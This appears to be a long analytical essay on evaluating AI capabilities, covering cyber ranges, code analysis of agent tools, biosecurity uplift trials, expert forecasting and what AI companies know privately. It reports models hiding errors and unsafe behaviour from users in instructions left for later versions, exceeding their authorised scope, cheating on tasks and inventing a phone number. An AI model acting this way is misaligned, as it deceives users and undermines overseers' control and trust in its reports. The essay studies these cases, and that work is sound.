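Designers usually plant flaws in a range for the agent to find, but the institute's next range, Zero Energy, has no planted flaws. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a simulated research company with separate networks for offices, management and research, encrypted internal traffic, and automatic protection on its machines. A security company helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The agent's only instruction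 was to gain control of the research network.

GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The agents designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the protected services and built their own tools. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, perhaps for a single run, and reports that the range took five months to build.

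The network was still easier to attack than its designers intended. A misconfigured router let the agents pose as machines inside the network and skip the outer defences. The institute had also turned off one of Windows' password protections, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and disabled the models' refusals. The machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. However, the cyber security centre's Peter Haigh pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

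Zero Energy had no human or AI defenders to notice the intrusion, and some evidence suggests that this matters. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on avoiding detection, compared with Sol's 51%. It also failed to break into Irregular's fully hardened targets. Staying hidden may now be the limiting step in an attack on a company with a good security team.

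The people who ran these tests needed to know little about building AI models but a great deal about networks and how to attack them. They applied that knowledge during five months of construction and still overlooked a router setting.

### What an agent's code allows

An agent's source code can show what its tools would let it do, including actions it has never taken, whereas a trial shows only what it did in a few runs. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness in how agents choose tools. The language model reads each tool's description but never its code, so a tool described as a weather forecast could also read a password file and send it to a stranger.

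Tools that are harmless alone can also leak secrets when used together. In one example, a tool that fetches news keeps its access key in memory shared by all the tools. Another tool saves the user's preferences by sending everything in that memory to a remote server. An agent that uses both sends the key to a server that doesn't need it, and neither tool's description mentions this.

ACaM looks for such combinations in five stages:

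1. It maps the agent's tools and every channel through which data can move, such as shared memory, files and network connections.
2. It labels the data in each channel as public, internal or secret.
3. It traces the labelled data through the code and records what each tool does, such as reading a secret or running newly written code.
4. A language model fills in what the structure of the code can't settle, such as whether a check on a user's role is a security check. It cannot overrule anything that the tracing has established.
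5. ACaM combines these findings across all the tools until nothing changes, then searches for dangerous routes, such as one from a secret to an outside server.

Santra and colleagues tested this on 10 real agents and 14 altered copies with planted leaks. ACaM scored 0.983 out of 1 at identifying what each component could do, on a measure that penalizes both missed abilities and false alarms. Code tracing without a language model scored 0.934, and the best results from language models alone averaged 0.814. The language models usually found where a planted leak began and ended, but they failed to give the full chain between those points 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM.

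The same team planted the leaks and wrote the answer key, so a test on 43 unaltered public agents is more informative. ACaM found 123 critical routes by which an attacker could run code or obtain passwords, and the team confirmed by hand that all of them existed in the code. It also found about 1,800 less severe routes, which only another AI agent checked. The team then built working attacks for ten of the routes. Two of these attacks ran the attacker's code while the agent was starting up, before the model had made any decision, so safety training could not have prevented them.

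To run ACaM, an assessor needs the agent's Python source code but not the model's weights or unpublished information about the model. An outsider can therefore run it on an open-source scaffold but not on a company's closed product. The analysis takes about a minute and costs less than a dollar per agent. ACaM can't analyze the inside of remote services that an agent calls, and it marks code it can't resolve as unknown instead of safe.

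ACaM assumes that the model might call any tool in any order, so its answer is closer than a trial's to the most the system could do. That maximum is of little use for an agent that can run any command, like the one in the Zhuhai case, because such an agent could do almost anything. Reading an agent's code also would not have revealed the flaw that OpenAI's models exploited in July, because the flaw was in a separate program.

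### A test shows a minimum

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a lower bound on an AI's capabilities but never an upper bound, because someone may later find a better scaffold. In one benchmark of a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

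Results from 2026 support the argument. When AISI limited GPT-5.5 to 2.5 million tokens per task, the model reliably solved five of the six longest tasks in a set of hacking exercises. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. On The Last Ones, scores were still rising as models approached 100 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have raised them further. The institute calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" in a post quoted by The Jakarta Post.

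If testers fail to produce a dangerous result, that is still evidence that attackers with fewer resources would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle rule out misuse of an existing model if they were better than any attacker at getting results from it. Testers who can turn off a model's refusals and train it further have an advantage over an attacker with only a customer account. They lose most of that advantage once the weights are public, and they may never have had it over a well-funded state.

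The minimum also applies only under the test's conditions. The Zero Energy runs show that Astra could take over a network with that router setting and no defenders, and a forecaster has to judge how closely a real company's network resembles that one.

Cheating makes even the minimum uncertain. METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon, usually the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scores attempts in which the model cheated. An employer would want to count those attempts as failures because the model didn't do what was asked. But getting around the rules may be the ability a forecaster of cyberattacks needs to measure, so the choice of scoring depends on the harm being forecast.

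### Asking a model how it would behave

Many safety tests describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, doubt that the answers reveal how an agent built on the same model would behave. They imagine telling a model in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asking whether it would. A real agent would find the news in an email, among lunch plans, office chat and a fire safety policy. To copy itself, it would have to notice unprompted that copying was possible, then carry it out over many steps.

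The questionnaire therefore differs from the real situation in what the model reads, what it can do, how its surroundings respond and how it reasons. Relying on the questionnaire also means assuming that a model can predict its own behaviour accurately and is inclined to report it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say their argument is preliminary and the question is still open.

Similarly, OpenAI measured a sharp fall in attempted attacks when it gave a model ChatGPT's scaffold and instructions. If a model's behaviour varies that much between two scaffolds, its answers without a scaffold are weak evidence of how it will behave in either one. Those answers may still be useful for assessing a plain chatbot, which only answers questions.

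### Trials in the real world

Even a good range is a simulation, and Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that simulated tests can overstate or understate an AI's capabilities. A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble the test, which inflates its score. A capable agent can also fail because of an irrelevant obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA. The researchers recommend adding a few long, real tasks, in which people help the agent past such obstacles and then read the full record of what it did.

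In the first trial, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 with the open-source scaffold OpenClaw had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes, the agent built a breathing-exercise app, wrote a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had forgotten where to find its login details.

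The record contained details that a pass result alone would have hidden. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up. Building and submitting the app cost only $25 of the trial's roughly $1,000, and the agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being asked, it reorganised this work and cut its running costs from $35 to $3 an hour. An assessor who saw only the total would have greatly overestimated the cost of flooding the App Store with such apps. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple that such flooding was possible four weeks before they published.

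Kapoor and colleagues admit that one success is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed, that such trials are hard to repeat and can't be used to rank models, and that human help makes it unclear what the agent achieved. The trials are therefore good evidence that a task is feasible, but not of how much harm to expect.

A more basic obstacle to testing dangerous abilities is that nobody may break into a stranger's network to see whether an agent can do it. Testers can use companies that consent, or study the logs of real attacks, as Unit 42 did with the Zhuhai session. But attackers decide which attacks there are to study, and investigators see only the ones that someone caught.

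### Allowing for later improvements

A better scaffold may appear after a model's release, so a company that tests the model beforehand has to leave some margin. The usual method, which Barnett and Thiergart describe as a safety buffer, is to look for weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and to take precautions when they are found. Early frameworks from Anthropic and Google DeepMind set this out explicitly, and OpenAI's depended on it. The method fails if the weaker and dangerous abilities appear together, or if the gap between them is smaller than the company thought. A company that had seen GPT-4 Turbo exploit 5% of flaws might have thought a wide margin remained, but the new scaffold would have removed that margin without any change to the model.

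In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins, and that companies should keep checking their precautions after release because better scaffolds can raise the risk from an unchanged model. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%.

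The median score for risk limits and thresholds was 17%, and the best practices combined reached only 39%, the lowest such figure for any part of the grading. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. An outsider can't check whether a margin is wide enough if the limit it protects is undefined. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already listed, which would include unforeseen combinations of components.

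These grades measure companies' written commitments, not their actions, and involve some subjective judgement. A company could also reasonably dispute the standard, which follows an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the grading. But unless a company shares its internal tests, outsiders have little other evidence of how it accounts for future scaffolds.

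## How accurate have experts and generalist forecasters been?

Since 2021, several research groups have asked people for numerical forecasts about the near future of AI, then scored the answers. Unlike a handful of famous cases, these exercises include the failed forecasts as well as the successful ones. In some, people with different knowledge answered the same questions, so we can compare experts in AI or biology with people whose only proven skill is forecasting.

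### Predicting scores on AI tests

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the largest of these exercises, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022, the institute recruited 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They tried to persuade one another, and the institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and good arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

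Four of those questions concerned AI tests. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
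| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought these results were unlikely, the superforecasters more so than the experts. If the four questions were independent, the results would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, which is the product of the four ratios between the groups' probabilities. But all four results stem from the rapid improvement of language models. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

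Over all 38 questions, the experts had no measurable advantage. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

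In all these cases, the experts expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may have done better on AI because they knew the field, or because they were optimistic about technology in general and that happened to be right for AI.

A typical participant also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat the rule that extends the trend.

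The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt found a similar pattern for AI in an earlier experiment, which tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress, and that some scores were so high that their forecasts had given them very little probability. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, meaning that their probabilities most closely matched how often things happened. Superforecasters on another site, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most. In the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved, but those of the superforecasters were still too low.

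A survey for 2025 had better results. AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, asked its readers to predict where several measures would stand at the end of the year, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI helped analyse the results:

| Test | Best score when the survey was taken | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
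| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Some respondents worked from lower starting scores because OpenAI's o3 model set several new records around the time the survey opened. The median forecast was still within a point of the result on FrontierMath and very close on RE-Bench, but it was 20 points too low on Cybench, the test most directly relevant to cyberattacks.

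The written reasons from a few dozen respondents suggest what went wrong. Some thought the tasks sounded hard and did not extrapolate from the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny. Someone who knew the companies' publication plans could have corrected the second mistake without knowing anything about hacking.

Most of these respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of experts. Of the 73% who claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who expected such machines later were slightly more accurate, though not by a statistically significant margin, so confidence in AI at a time of fast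 progress may not explain how well the group did.

The survey's respondents also forecast only one year ahead, while the tournament's participants forecast almost three years ahead, past the release of ChatGPT. A fair comparison would have required both groups to answer the same questions on the same day.

Respondents forecast AI's test scores well but its effects less accurately. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The median respondent also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the true figure.

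### A virology test and the risk of an epidemic

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which was also behind the tournament, asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how far new AI abilities would raise the risk of an epidemic. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 in 2028.

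The experts then considered thirteen capabilities that AI might gain. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert estimated that the risk would be 1.5% if AI could do this, five times the earlier estimate.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent thought AI would not match the top team on the test until after 2030. The institute then checked with SecureBio, the non-profit that helped write the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team in April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* gives o3's score as 43.8%, while individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. The experts in the study knew biology well, but the question also required them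 to forecast AI progress.

The missed date should have affected the risk estimate too. A forecaster who gives 0.3% overall, and 1.5% if AI passes the test in time, can't believe that AI has more than a 20% chance of passing it, because 20% of 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. Once a model had passed, consistency called for an estimate of about 1.5%. (The median of a group needn't obey this rule exactly, but each member should.)

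Later, the institute surveyed another panel about 2028. The question was broader because an outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage also counted, but the median answer was again 0.3%. The two panels may have contained different people, and the later one may have given less weight to the test. Still, policymakers should be careful with statements like "if AI can do this, the risk will be five times as high", because forecasters may not change their estimates accordingly when the condition comes true.

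### Novices in a laboratory

Answering questions about experiments is different from doing them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people with almost no laboratory experience do work similar to building a virus from its genetic sequence. They ran the trial for the non-profit Active Site from June to August 2025.

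The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use language models. That group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology requests switched off. Each person worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

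The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that biologists use as a laboratory tool. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that the trial had little power to detect a difference, so that result doesn't show that AI was useless. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have found a significant effect only about 36% of the time. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and those who succeeded with AI did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval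 from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised separate tasks without joining them into one project.

### Forecasts of the trial

Before the results of Hong and colleagues' study came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median forecasts with the outcome. Hong and colleagues had also assumed success rates when deciding how many people to recruit.

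| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| The trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' median fell between those of the other two groups. On both success rates, the superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off. The trial's designers had consulted experts and run pilot tests, but their assumptions were also much too high. They needed those figures for planning, so they may have put less care into them than into a scored forecast.

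The ranking of the groups is uncertain, because 17 virologists and one trial are too few to establish it. The virologists' forecasts did not differ significantly from everyone else's (p = 0.065 for success with AI and 0.179 for success without it), nor did the superforecasters' from those of all the experts together (p = 0.239 and 0.727). When Parry and colleagues redrew the sample at random many times, the three groups kept the same order in over 75% of cases, so the order is more likely right than not.

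It is much clearer that everyone expected too many successes. If people with AI had a 16% chance of success, as the superforecasters estimated, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes in only about one in 300 such trials. If the chance were 40%, as the virologists estimated, so few successes would be practically impossible.

It is harder to say whether the forecasters overestimated how much AI helps. They were also too optimistic about people who had only the internet, so part of their mistake was about novices, not AI. The trial's 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.3 implied by the forecasters' medians. The virologists' medians were the least accurate on the success rates but implied a ratio of 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it shows that the superforecasters'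 advantage depends on whether we judge forecasts of the success rates or of the ratio between them.

Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected a 7% success rate with AI if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. If a repeat instead produced success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, they would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%.

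### High scores and practical help

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Many of the AI models were the same as in the laboratory trial. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

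The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts scored 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%. A model's score is therefore a poor measure of how well a novice will do with it, even before any lab work.

People underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests and overestimated how many beginners would succeed in a laboratory with its help. There is only limited evidence that AI experts are better at predicting test scores and generalists are better at predicting practical effects. The evidence on tests comes from four related questions in the tournament and from Steinhardt's experiment, and the evidence on practical effects comes from one trial. A simpler explanation is that experts expected more of technology throughout,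 which was right for AI tests but wrong for climate machinery and for beginners using chatbots.

One result from the AI Digest survey seems to point the other way. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which it did. Epoch AI concludes that people had underestimated how much AI would help non-experts. But OpenAI set the rating itself, at a time when several companies were adding safeguards because they could not rule out such help. The rating therefore depended on OpenAI's caution as well as its model's usefulness.

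How much a newer model would help depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill, better advice would not do much for them. But more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, a task that was supposed to depend heavily on such skill. Participants did worse at assembling DNA, where the models frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, said the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and also found frequent incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Models that make fewer mistakes might therefore help much more, and the forecast of 7% for 2026 could be too low.

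Later studies have not yet answered that. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human trials from 2023 onwards. Two from 2024 found no significant benefit from AI. In a 2025 trial, people scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. The other two controlled laboratory trials it lists had only eight and ten participants.

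*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that AI may help much more with digital than physical work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Half of the participants in the laboratory trial came from biological subjects, but the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in techniques such as growing cells or assembling DNA, and a serious attacker might well have that experience.

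In November 2026, the AI company Reflection described a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's model Beam or the open-weight model Kimi K3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that nobody tested whether the plans would work, and that Reflection was only beginning laboratory trials with more capable models. Forecasters who want public laboratory evidence still have to rely mainly on results from mid-2025 models.

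### Do the staff of AI companies forecast better?

None of these studies scored AI company staff separately. The experts in the 2025 biology study included university scientists and think tank researchers. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey may have worked for AI companies, but Epoch AI's analysis does not separate them from the rest.

In Steinhardt's experiment, machine-learning researchers improved with practice while superforecasters kept underestimating, which is weak evidence in favour of staff. But the designers of the laboratory trial knew more about it than anyone and still expected far too much. Neither the researchers nor the designers worked with a company's unreleased models, so we can't infer much from either result about the value of company information.

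A proper comparison would put the same questions to staff and outsiders on the same day, and record which staff had seen unpublished results. It would also leave out questions that the staff can settle themselves. For example, an OpenAI employee who predicted that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating might have been present when the company made that decision.

### Should anyone trust a probability of catastrophe?

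In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can justify an estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, so governments should not restrict people's freedom based on one.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who forecasts the chance of extinction by AI is guessing, because there are no past cases or theory to work from. An insurer can justify the chance of a car accident by pointing to thousands of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid that nobody has seen, because physics connects the size of an asteroid to the damage it does and to how often such impacts occur. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the range of guesses about AI in the persuasion tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance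 of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so close to zero that the bar was invisible on the chart.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. The average difference in their scores is so small compared with the luck in each result that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show who was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

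Those numbers depend on mixing rare events with common ones. Suppose we ask only about events whose true probability is one in a million. A forecaster who always says 1% expects three of them in every 300 questions. If that forecast were right and the questions were independent, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a few hundred questions would be enough to show that 1% is too high. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that nobody can find 300 questions similar enough to human extinction, but then the problem is again the missing reference class, not the scoring.

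Forecasters have replied that policymakers can't avoid such judgements. Anyone who calls a risk "negligible" is also making a forecast, but in a word that readers will take to mean different numbers. One reader commented on the essay that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Forecasters add that it is useful to see a number change. Although no two wars are alike, Metaculus's forecast of whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was informative. The probability stood at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion, when newspapers still disagreed.

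The persuasion tournament gives little support to their further claim that we can learn whom to trust about distant dangers by seeing who is right about AI in the short run. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on any of the long-term risks, so the results do not yet favour the worried or the unworried. On the AI questions that have since been answered, AI experts were closer than forecasting specialists, which undercuts Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that if we use these numbers at all, we should prefer the specialists'.

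Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, because these come up often enough for people to build a track record. Whether an agent would finish the Cooling Tower range by June would have been a question of this kind, as would the success rate in a repeat of the laboratory trial. The chance that 100,000 people die as a result is much closer to the kind of number they reject. The panel's answers suggest why, since its median estimate of that chance changed by only a tenth of a percentage point after an experiment that most members had badly mispredicted.

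## What do AI companies know that outside assessors do not?

There is no scored comparison of forecasts by company staff and outsiders, so we can't directly measure how much company information helps a forecaster. But we know roughly what the companies keep private, and in 2026 a few outsiders saw some of it. One result from inside Anthropic surprised even people who study AI progress professionally.

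### What stays private, and what it would change

AI companies often have better models than any the public can use. In October 2026, TNW reported that OpenAI had published 722 mathematics papers by a model it had not released. The papers are evidence that such a system is feasible, but they don't show how many attempts failed or whether the model is as good at finding software flaws as it is at proofs. OpenAI's staff can test its ability to find flaws by connecting it to hacking tools, but outsiders can't.

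OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra that month but shelved it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An outsider who assumed that new models are released on schedule would have expected outside developers to be building agents on it by November. Someone who had seen the test results would have predicted a later date and known that OpenAI already had a model that sometimes did more than its operators had allowed.

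Knowing how models are trained mainly improves forecasts of timing. An outsider has to use published figures, which disagree widely, to estimate how fast algorithms improve, while a developer can look up how much computation each of its last few models needed. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives OpenAI 0 for disclosing how it acquired the training data for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had named only broad sources, such as the public internet, partners and users.

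Training records can also show habits that a finished model might hide. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to conceal errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. OpenAI published this itself. If it hadn't, a tester with access only to the released model would have had little reason to look for such instructions.

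Companies publish some internal test results, but the public wording can leave out information. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Both versions are accurate, but a forecaster who read only the public one could reasonably have guessed 1.5.

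Inside the company, a model may also be part of a very different system, where it can run with wider permissions, without the public version's safeguards, and in a great many copies. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model. A forecast that ignores those monitors and procedures may overestimate or underestimate the harm.

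Perhaps the most useful private information is about incidents, because each one shows that some combination of capabilities has already worked, or nearly worked, outside a planned test. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state has an incentive to count generously, and OpenAI may dispute the number. To turn even an agreed count into a rate, a forecaster would also need to know how many agents OpenAI ran and for how long, figures that OpenAI also has.

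### How far behind are published studies?

Many outsiders rely on academic studies, which often lag behind even the models that anyone can use. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured this lag in *Frontier Lag*. They began with 112,303 papers from 2022 to early 2026 whose records mention language models, and had a language model sort them by title and abstract. In 18,574 of the papers, researchers had tested a named model on a practical task, such as one in medicine, law or programming, and reported a numerical result. For 12,668 of these, Gringras and Salahshoor could use the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the strongest model tested with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test.

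The median paper tested a model that was 10.45 points behind the best model at the time. The best models gained about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the typical model tested was about a year out of date. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

The median gap of 10.45 points depends partly on guesses about test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full give the date when the researchers ran their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date six months before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. In the 746 scored papers that do give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about four months. This may be because researchers who report their dates choose better models, or because the assumed dates are too late, which would make the gap in the other papers look larger than it was. Many papers also mention "ChatGPT" without a version,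 which the audit treats as GPT-3.5. This assumption matters less, since assigning versions by date instead lowers the median only to 9.01.

The gap also excludes the time between the test and publication. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, a much smaller audit from 2026, examined 40 publications and found that the newest model each one named was typically about nine months old at publication. Because the sample was hand-picked, the result supports the larger audit's conclusion but can't confirm its figure.

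Besides the use of old models, another problem is that only 21.2% of the full papers on models that can reason at length before answering report whether the researchers had turned this reasoning on. Gringras and Salahshoor also show how small handicaps compound. If nine settings each leave a model with 95% of its ability, and their effects are independent, the model keeps 0.95^9, or 63%, of its ability. They acknowledge that real settings interact, so this is only an illustration.

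About half of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. Someone who reads that AI can't do a task may be reading about a cheap, old model without tools. But neither audit repeated any experiments, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change with a current model.

### Four levels of access

An assessor who wants to do better than the published literature needs access, and more access lets them ask different questions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the distinctions that later proposals use. Black-box access means sending a model queries and reading its answers. White-box access also includes the model's inner workings, and outside-the-box access covers information such as training methods, documentation and internal test findings.

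An assessor who can only query a model can still connect it to a scaffold and tools and see what the combination does today, with the developer's safeguards in place. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an audit. It lets the assessor try new inputs at will and repeat them easily, without needing to know how the model works inside. The paper also claims that the results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is too strong, since the same model can behave very differently under another scaffold.

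Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen examples. An assessor who can fine-tune a model can test what the combination could do if an attacker trained the model to stop refusing, or to practise one step of an attack. Anyone can try this with an open-weight model. With a closed model, the results show what might happen if someone stole the weights or the company released them.

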